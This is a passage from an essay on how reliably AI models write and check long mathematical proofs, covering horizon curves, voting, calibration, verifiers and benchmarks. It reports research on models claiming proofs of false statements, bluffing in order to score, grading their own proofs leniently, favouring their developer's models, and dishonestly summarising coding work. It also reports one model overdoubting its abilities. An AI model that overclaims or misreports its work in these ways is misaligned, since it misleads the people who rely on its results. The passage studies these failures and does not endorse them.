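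Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the more complicated one that METR used. In February 2026, after seeing a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which gives the probability of success as

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the timescale and k determines how the failure rate changes. If k is 1 the rate is constant, and if k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. For every AI model the estimate was clearly below 1, mostly around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37.

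A falling failure rate means that more failures come early. For the same 50 per cent horizon, the model does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones, so the horizons for high reliability are shorter. The table applies three curves to a 27-hour horizon. One is the log-logistic, the type of curve METR uses, with a slope that makes the 80 per cent horizon a quarter of the 50 per cent one. METR measured about that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

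| Curve | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | about 4 hours | just under 24 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 3 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 70 minutes | 84 seconds |

Ord says the log-logistic and Weibull curves fit the data about equally well, and he calls the 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton's estimates also come from earlier models and tasks, so they may not apply to the latest ones.

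None of these curves shows what happens within a single task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall over time even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a rate of 1 per hour. A model then succeeds on 64 per cent of one-hour tasks. If a single constant rate produced that result, the model would succeed on 16 per cent of four-hour tasks, but in the mixture it succeeds on 34 per cent. Nearly all of those successes come from the easy half.

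Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. As Zhao notes, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts were independent. Differences between tasks therefore explain much of the variation in results. After allowing for them, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. The rates seemed to rise for the five strongest models in an older release of METR's data, but in a newer release the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Even a real rise could occur simply because tasks become harder for models faster than they become longer for people. To settle the question, someone would have to test the same task at several lengths.

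So the newer data do not fit a single constant rate, and it is unclear what should replace it. The horizons are also rough. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take people two minutes.

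If the chance of success really halved with every 27 hours of work, very long proofs would be practically impossible. At the 2008 rate of a week a page, formalising Wiles's 129 pages on Fermat's Last Theorem would take 129 working weeks, or about 5,200 hours, not counting the mathematics he cites. Over more than 190 half-lives, the chance of success would fall to less than one in 10⁵⁷. Claude finished the formal proof in 11 days. The difference is that METR scores a single attempt at the end, whereas Lean rejected faulty lemmas as Claude wrote them, so Claude could retry each one before anything else depended on it.

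### Splitting and voting

Stopping errors from accumulating does not require a proof assistant, at least in a simple task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole list of moves did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

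The researchers split the task so that each call to the model produced just one move. The model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, they kept asking for answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, and accepted that one. They also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which were more likely to be wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

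Voting works so well here because each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a large factor. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If a single answer is wrong with probability p, the right one then wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

If a model has a 0.001 chance of error on each move and gives only one answer per move, it has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring the accepted answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need few extra votes per move.

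Research proofs rarely meet the conditions that made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, whereas finding the strategy is often the hardest part of a research proof. The position of 20 disks fits in a line or two and contains everything the next call needs, but a step in a proof may depend on dozens of earlier results. Each position also had only one right move, so a program could count identical answers. Two valid proofs of the same lemma may have almost no wording in common, so a person or another model would have to judge whether they make the same argument.

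For voting to work, the right answer also has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one only 23 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces this to below 2 per cent. More voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win in such cases, which are most likely to occur at the hard steps, where a proof most needs checking.

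For voting to work, errors in separate attempts must also be largely independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. Errors on METR's tasks seem much less independent, since attempts at the same task often succeed or fail together. Even in the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting let models do only slightly longer sums.

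Lean avoids most of these difficulties because its kernel can identify a correct proof even when nearly every attempt is wrong. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a lemma on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one proof that the kernel accepts, and the kernel rejects the 495 or so failures. With natural-language proofs, someone has to find the five or so correct ones. A checker that accepted every correct proof and only 1 per cent of the wrong ones would still pass about as many wrong proofs as correct ones.

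## Why a model's confidence in its own proof is weak evidence

The easiest way to find the few sound proofs among 500 attempts would be to ask the model that wrote them how likely each one is to be sound. It will readily give percentages, but these help only if they match how often such proofs are sound. Researchers have standard ways of measuring that match.

### Measuring confidence

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she gives. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) take this definition from a 1982 paper by A. P. Dawid and apply it to language models. A model is calibrated about its proofs if 70 per cent of those it rates 70 per cent likely to be sound are sound, and so on.

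Suppose a model writes 100 proofs and states its confidence in each, and experts then mark them all. A reliability table sorts the proofs by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the experts' marks. The numbers here are invented.

| Stated confidence | Proofs | Sound proofs | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

If the model were calibrated, the first and last columns would match. It is overconfident in every row, most of all in the bottom one, where 15 of the 50 proofs it rated most confidently are wrong. Its average confidence is 83.5 per cent, but only 63 of the 100 proofs are correct.

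The Brier score summarises such results as the average of (p − o)² over all the proofs, where p is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a sound proof and 0 for an unsound one. Lower scores are better. At 95 per cent confidence, a sound proof adds 0.0025 to the sum being averaged, while an unsound one adds 0.9025. The model in the table scores 0.272, which is worse than the 0.233 it would have scored by giving every proof the same confidence of 63 per cent.

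That constant answer would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between proofs. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates sound proofs from unsound ones, usually with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen sound proof has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The model in the table scores 0.59.

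An overconfident model can still be good at distinguishing correct proofs from incorrect ones. Readers can then correct its stated confidence using a reliability table, which shows how often the model was right at each confidence level. But making that table requires many graded proofs of the same kind, and nobody has a hundred graded proofs of 60,000 pages each.

### Three places to look for confidence

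Software can record the probability a model gives each token it writes. On multiple-choice questions, where the single token A, B, C or D is the whole answer, the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4 closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning. They matched less well afterward, as OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show. In a proof, no single token stands for the claim that the argument is sound. An average over all the tokens mostly measures how predictable the wording was, so a false step in familiar language may score better than a correct but unusual idea.

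If asked how sure it is of a proof, a model generates its answer in the same way it generated the proof. The proof's tone also conveys a kind of confidence, which readers have long used as a clue to its quality. Tao told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". He said the models' proofs "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

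A third possibility is to have the model check its finished proof for mistakes. Checking involves new work, so the model may find an error that it missed while writing. It may also miss the error again for the same reason, such as misremembering a theorem. A model can assign high probability to the tokens of a proof and state 95 per cent confidence in it, but still fail the proof when grading it.

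### Good confidence in steps, bad confidence in proofs

A model that is calibrated on single steps may not be calibrated on the whole proof. Suppose every proof has ten steps, the model gives each step 90 per cent confidence, and exactly 90 per cent of all the steps are right. The model is then perfectly calibrated on the steps, but the share of sound proofs can be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if all the errors fall in one proof in ten, 0 if every proof has exactly one wrong step, and about 35 per cent if errors occur independently.

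To calculate the chance that a whole proof is correct, the model would need to multiply together the chances that each step is right given that all the earlier ones are. Over a long proof, small errors in these chances have a large effect on the result. If the model puts the chance at 99.9 per cent for each step and the true figure is 99.8 per cent, it will give a 1,000-step proof a 37 per cent chance of being sound when the real chance is under 14 per cent. Experts would struggle to tell which figure was right by marking 1,000 steps, because they would expect to find one error if the first were right and two if the second were.

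The percentages that models give for their confidence are much too coarse for judging steps in a long proof. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 91.4 per cent of the figures given by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1 per cent for reasoning models. The highest multiple of 5 below 100 is 95, but a step in a long proof has to be far more than 95 per cent reliable.

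Asking a model for one confidence figure for the whole proof avoids multiplying its confidence in each step, but that figure can still be badly off for harder problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found a strong link between confidence and accuracy overall, and a stronger one for reasoning models, but overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. So well-calibrated confidence on textbook lemmas is weak evidence that a model's confidence in its proof of an open problem is reliable.

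### What training rewards

Developers have often used problems with a short final answer for reinforcement learning in mathematics, because a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. If the answer is 12, a solution that reaches 12 through two sign errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. Such training does not directly teach the model to notice the errors.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that DeepSeek and others had trained on final answers still frequently wrote invalid proofs, and that they often approved invalid proofs even when the flaws were obvious.

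The way language models are tested also rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the other gave partial credit. They argue that developers teach their models to bluff by tuning them to do well on such tests.

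Most of the paper's examples are about facts, such as a person's birthday, but the same arithmetic applies to proofs. On a test that only accepts full proofs, a model with a 2 per cent chance of proving a theorem does best by submitting something that looks like a complete proof. Admitting that it could not prove the theorem and giving the case it can prove would be far more useful to a mathematician, but would score zero.

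Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the proof with a 2 per cent chance would lose 8.8 points on average. The model would do better to admit defeat. The rule works well for tests with an answer key, but for proofs it needs a marker who can recognise an unsound one.

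When Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws. The model could improve a proof when it received outside criticism, but it did not judge its own work as strictly as the verifier did.

They therefore trained the model to write each proof together with an assessment, and rewarded both. The verifier and the model each marked the proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier's mark made up 76 per cent of the reward. The other 24 per cent depended on how close the model's mark was to the verifier's, and on whether the faults it reported were real. For a reply in the right format with a well-argued assessment, the rewards in the extreme cases are as follows.

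| Verifier's mark | Model calls its proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | complete | 1.00 |
| 1 | fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| 0 | fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| 0 | complete | 0 |

A model with a bad proof now gains by admitting it. But if these are the only possible cases, the model does better by calling its proof complete whenever the chance that it is complete exceeds 50 per cent. A proof that is 51 per cent likely to be sound therefore gets the same verdict as one that is 99 per cent likely to be, even though the difference matters greatly for a lemma that thousands of later steps depend on.

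The training seems to have worked on competition problems. For each of 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model produced 32 proofs through repeated revision, and the proofs it marked highest scored well above the average. DeepSeek's verifier gave those scores, so the result partly shows that the model had learned to mark proofs as the verifier does. In a separate test on three competitions, human experts marked the best proofs. The model fully solved 11 of the 12 problems in one of these competitions, the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. On problems it had not fully solved, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

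*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar gain from training a model to state its confidence. After training, the model expressed uncertainty instead of confidence when it was wrong, and its accuracy did not suffer. The paper attributes this to a weak internal signal of reliability that the model already had and that training helped it express. If so, such training can't help when a model has no internal signal that a lemma is false.

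### Models marking their own proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a high-school contest of six problems, all requiring proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the 2025 problems within hours of their release. Each model attempted each problem four times, and former olympiad contestants marked the proofs. Most of the eleven models eventually tested scored below 5 per cent, yet they almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. In two attempts, however, OpenAI's o3 conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution.

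Petrov and colleagues also had three of the models mark the proofs, giving them a marking scheme and a correct solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, gives comparable figures for the 2026 contest. The table shows the score each model gave its own proofs, as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Contest | Human marks | Model's own marks |
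|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2025 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 | 2025 | 4% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 19% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 47% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 95% | 96% |

The gap between the last two columns has shrunk considerably, partly because better proofs leave less room for inflated marks. A fairer comparison is how much of what human graders deducted each model restored when grading its own proofs. The share was about 45 per cent for o3-mini in 2025 and about 44 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 restored about 22 per cent, roughly the same as o4-mini the year before. GPT-5.4 restored about 12 per cent, but it had lost so few marks that this figure means little. So two of the three newer models wrote much better proofs, but they were not clearly stricter about their own failures than the best self-marker of 2025.

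Both contests had only six problems. Also, the human reviewers in 2026 were checking marks that a panel of models had proposed, which may have brought their own marks closer to the models'.

These results reflect general leniency more than favouritism towards a model's own proofs. Gemini raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 47 to 66 per cent, a bigger increase than it gave itself, and in 2025 o3-mini marked Claude 3.7's proofs about as generously as its own. The clearest case of favouritism was o4-mini, which gave OpenAI models' proofs 41.3 per cent more points than other models' proofs, relative to the human marks.

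A model seems to treat its own text differently while it is still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own reply so far or in text from someone else, such as the user. Models often corrected the error in the user's text but continued without correcting it in their own. The "blind spot", which is how much less often a model corrects the error in its own text, was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It averaged 64.5 per cent for fourteen open-weight models, as cited in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

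Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models were evidently able to spot most of these errors but did not stop to check for them. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes this to training text in which writers rarely correct themselves. Reasoning models now often write "wait" and reconsider, so the blind spot is probably smaller in today's leading models.

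A very long proof may partly avoid the problem, because an agent that opens a file from an earlier run reads it as if someone else had written it. But this only helps if the agent opens a lemma's proof, and it usually loads just the statement.

### Proving false theorems

Experimenters can test whether a model overclaims by asking it to prove a statement they know is false. They don't need to mark the proofs, because any proof of a false statement must be wrong.

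*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 such statements, adapted from 2025 competition problems. One problem asked for all functions f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards, that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) for a fixed positive integer c. The altered version asked for a proof that some function other than zero satisfies the equation, although none does. A language model made the changes, and a former olympiad medallist checked them and kept only statements that looked plausible.

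Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 did best, offering a proof of the false statement in 29 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2 per cent. On the problems that required full proofs, GPT-5's rate was 21.5 per cent when it could solve the original problem and 47.7 per cent when it could not. This is worrying for research, where nobody has yet solved the original problem.

The team also made it look as if the model had come up with the false theorem itself earlier in the conversation. The rate of false proofs then rose by up to 15.6 per cent. An agent working on a long proof is often in a similar position, since it proposes its own lemmas and then tries to prove them.

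Stated confidence was little help in finding the honest replies. The researchers drew 16 replies from each of two Qwen models and selected the one with the highest or the lowest confidence. The only noticeable gain was a 6.4 per cent reduction in false proofs, from choosing the reply in which the larger model was *least* confident. Telling the models to check the statement before trying to prove it was more effective. This cut false proofs by 34.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, mostly because the model corrected the statement without saying so and proved the true version.

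*Beyond Benchmarks* gives May 2026 results for newer models, using false statements made by altering claims from recent research papers. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 71.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 4.5 per cent, so it claimed to prove nearly all of the false statements.

A model can be good at mathematics and still claim to prove false statements. GPT-5.4 scored 95 per cent on the olympiad and marked its own olympiad proofs almost exactly as people did, but it claimed to prove more than 60 per cent of the false research statements. These statements are much harder than the 2025 ones, so the two sets of figures do not show that models got worse. The large improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that a developer can reduce such claims quickly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger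 models since.

### Does confidence get worse as the output gets longer?

Olympiad proofs rarely fill more than a few pages, and the texts with planted errors are even shorter, so applying any of these results to a proof of several hundred pages is extrapolation. The experiments that vary the length of the output mostly use problems with short answers, and their results conflict.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that longer reasoning can raise a model's confidence without changing the chance that its answer is right. If the model settles on an answer at the start and builds everything afterwards on it, the text becomes more consistent with itself and the model's confidence rises. The argument assumes that the model never changes its answer, which reasoning models often do. Still, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe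 and colleagues in which models became more overconfident when they had more room to reason. On problems with several solutions, however, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence, and that confidence fell further as the problems got harder.

Measures of a model's confidence can also reflect little more than the length of its answer. On short problems, models tend to write more when they are struggling, so shorter answers are more often right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on a standard set of competition problems and found that length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93. For one of these models, counting words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" gave an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after the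 effect of length was removed. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) likewise concludes that much of what token probabilities detect is length.

It is risky to use a confidence measure developed on short problems for research proofs if it mainly tracks length. A proof may be long because the model couldn't find a working argument or because the theorem needs a long proof, and length alone doesn't distinguish the two.

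The most relevant test of long runs, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), was on web research. Five open-weight models answered difficult questions with up to 80 searches and page visits each, and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. This is good evidence that a model's confidence can be informative after a long piece of work. Stated confidence also did better than every measure based on token probabilities. One standard token measure was barely better than chance for Kimi K2.6, the largest model tested.

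Halfway through, however, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90 per cent of the way through, none reached 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agents changed their line of search an average of 8.5 times per run, so their confidence halfway through was often about an approach they later gave up. The same should be true of proof searches, where most ideas fail. An agent's confidence in the middle of a long attempt is therefore probably weak evidence that it will succeed.

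It is less clear that the good result at the end carries over to proofs. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent as it searched, then jumped to 85 per cent when it opened a page about a man who fitted the description. An agent doing web research can check its answer against the clues in the question and documents that other people wrote, whereas an agent that finishes a natural-language proof can check it mainly against its own reasoning.

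Developers' own tests suggest that models have become more honest about another kind of long work, programming. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised its own coding work dishonestly 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp fall in invented work from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

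It is easier for a model to report unfinished work honestly than to judge a finished proof correctly. Its context window shows whether it skipped a test, but may not show that a lemma it used is false. The Fable 5.1 system card also shows that one kind of honesty can improve from one model to the next while another gets worse. When answering factual questions from memory, Fable 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

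### When Claude was too doubtful

Models can also have too little confidence. When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, it at first doubted that it could make meaningful progress. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training text that such problems are extremely hard and that AI models are limited. After its first 650 ideas failed, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told it to try again. Most of his later messages were encouragement along the lines of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

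The run produced, as a by-product, a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the non-trivial zeros have real part ½, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2 per cent. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*) that the AI seemed to have made "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution".

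Claude mainly doubted that it would get anywhere, not that a proof it had already written was correct. Those doubts were still badly wrong, and the result might not exist if Sumner had accepted them. But his encouragement contained no mathematics. If such messages can make a model drop a mistaken doubt, they can presumably also make it drop a justified one, and the experiments with false theorems show how readily models supply the proof a user asks for.

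Claude had some subagents referee the proofs and search for counterexamples, had others prove the result again from scratch, and recommended that a human number theorist check the paper. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, then studied the argument, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another Anthropic employee also produced a Lean version.

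The episode is a single case that Anthropic chose to publicise, but it complicates the idea of penalising models for wrong answers. If a failed attempt loses nine points and giving up loses none, a model that estimates its chance of success at 1 per cent should not start on a famous open problem. A developer who wants both ambition and honesty would have to penalise false claims of success rather than failed attempts.

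## How well models check proofs written by others

A developer who cannot rely on a model to assess its own proof can have another model, called a verifier, read the natural-language proof and judge whether it is correct. The verifier can make a false acceptance, which passes a wrong proof, or a false rejection, which turns down a correct one. False acceptances are usually worse for anyone who wants to use the theorem, because nobody has a reason to recheck an accepted proof.

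### Generate, verify, revise

Developers often build the verifier into the search for a proof. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this in Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Gemini models and works entirely in natural language. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows the same loop as a flowchart.

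1. The Generator receives the problem and writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier receives the candidate, separated from the long reasoning that led to it, and returns one of three verdicts: correct, minor fixes needed, or critically flawed.
3. If the candidate needs minor fixes, the Reviser edits it and the Verifier reads the new version. If it is critically flawed, the Generator starts again.
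4. The loop stops when the Verifier approves a candidate or when the attempts reach a limit set in advance. In the second case Aletheia returns no solution.

DeepMind made checking a separate step because a model often caught flaws it had missed when it reread the finished text without its earlier reasoning. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may encourage the model to bluff while writing, or that the long reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion.

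The design seems to help. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93 per cent, slightly more than its base model scored without the loop, even when the base model used more computing power. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored roughly 46 per cent and the base model about 38 per cent. These comparisons are between whole systems, so some of the gain may come from the revising.

Aletheia returns an answer only if its Verifier has approved it, so every wrong answer it returns is one that the Verifier wrongly accepted. Human graders put its accuracy at 96 per cent on the 29 olympiad problems it answered. It answered fewer than 60 per cent of the PhD-level exercises, and just over 82 per cent of those answers were right.

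A harder test, First Proof, came in February 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that eleven mathematicians took its ten problems from their current research. DeepMind ran Aletheia twice, with different base models. Both runs returned answers to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Each answer had passed the Verifier and a further checking prompt. By majority opinion, experts judged nine of the twelve answers correct. Of the other three, one was inadequate, one was based on a misreading of the question, and one, to Problem 7, had a critical flaw. The other run solved Problem 7 correctly.

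The experts did not always agree either. On Problem 8, five of the seven who read the better answer thought it correct.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Aletheia's results depend on both how good its Generator is and how strict its Verifier is. Researchers measure a verifier alone by giving it proofs that people have already graded.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked all 1,860 steps. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The annotators counted a step as wrong if it was unjustified or depended on an earlier mistake, and a solution as correct only if every step was correct.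 The published rates correspond to 42 correct solutions and 158 wrong ones.

The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps. The table shows six of them.

| Verifier | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 6 of 42 (14.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 of 158 (9.5%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32 of 158 (20.3%) | 5 of 42 (11.9%) |
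| o3 | 38 of 158 (24.1%) | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 of 158 (41.1%) | 1 of 42 (2.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 126 of 158 (79.7%) | 1 of 42 (2.4%) |

The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every solution. GPT-4.1 rejected only one correct solution because it rejected so few solutions at all. In one case, Gemini claimed that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, another of the 29 models, approved the step without mentioning the gap.

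GPT-5 was much better at rejecting wrong solutions than at finding the errors in them. When the researchers asked it for the first wrong step, it answered correctly for only 63 per cent of the wrong solutions. In a loop like Aletheia's, the Reviser needs the location of the error. If the verifier flags the wrong step, the Reviser may rewrite a sound passage and leave the error in place.

Better provers may also make errors that are harder to catch. All three models that wrote the solutions found mistakes more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in that of the other two. GPT-5 and Gemini both missed Gemini's errors most often. So a verifier's score on proofs by older models may overstate how well it will check proofs by newer, stronger ones.

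In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested models on the grading part of IMO-Bench, a collection of tests from Google DeepMind. The models had to sort 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems into four classes: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The classes were about equal in size, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The best model, o3, scored 54 per cent. Many of its mistakes may have been between neighbouring classes, and the overall score does not show how many wrong proofs it called correct.

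The same team reported much better results for an automatic grader that was given a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, the grader's average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on the harder problems and 0.96 on the easier ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But each average covered 30 problems, so marks that were too high could cancel marks that were too low. On individual proofs, the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional solutions. It is reasonable for ranking models, but someone with a proof of an open problem has no reference solution to give it and only one proof to judge.

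The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) warns that the automatic grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, but when the project tested its own system, the grader's marks agreed closely with blind marks from human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's olympiad proofs much higher marks than people did. Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 (*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*) that language models used as checkers still missed many errors and found some that did not exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then, which probably make fewer such mistakes.

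### Does accuracy fall with length?

The solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps. Neither Hard2Verify nor IMO-Bench breaks down its main results by proof length, and neither includes anything as long as a research paper. Aletheia's accuracy was lower on PhD-level exercises than on olympiad problems, but the exercises were harder and drew on more specialised mathematics, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of length.

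Until recently, models had written few long proofs on which to test verifiers. Castelvecchi wrote in May 2026 that current models could produce at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told him that internal models might soon reach ten pages, but that a hundred was beyond them. Less than four months later, OpenAI's agents produced about a hundred pages on the Navier–Stokes equations. Marking such proofs also takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs an hour and a half to mark a competition solution, a hundred-page proof could take weeks, and a benchmark needs many such proofs.

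False rejections, at least, will probably become a problem in long proofs. Suppose a verifier has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step, independently of the others. A correct ten-step proof would pass without an objection about 90 per cent of the time, but a correct 1,000-step proof would do so only about once in 23,000 attempts. A developer who rejected every long proof that drew an objection would reject practically all of them, so someone would have to sort about ten false objections from any real ones in each 1,000-step proof.

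In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 objected to 5.7 per cent of correct steps. If those objections had been independent and equally likely at every step, only about 58 per cent of correct nine-step solutions would have passed, but 86 per cent did. The false objections must therefore have clustered in some solutions, which would make long proofs somewhat easier to check than this calculation suggests.

The effect of length on false acceptances is harder to predict. A long first draft may contain so many errors that a verifier is almost certain to detect one. In Hard2Verify, a wrong solution had about five wrong steps on average, because every step that depended on a mistake also counted as wrong. GPT-5 missed 21 per cent of the wrong steps but accepted only 6 per cent of the wrong solutions. After many rounds of revision, though, a proof may contain only errors that the verifier cannot detect.

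A verifier has to read a proof in parts if the proof does not fit in its context window. It may then miss that a later part applies a lemma where the lemma's conditions do not hold, because the lemma and its later use each look correct on their own.

### What an acceptance is worth

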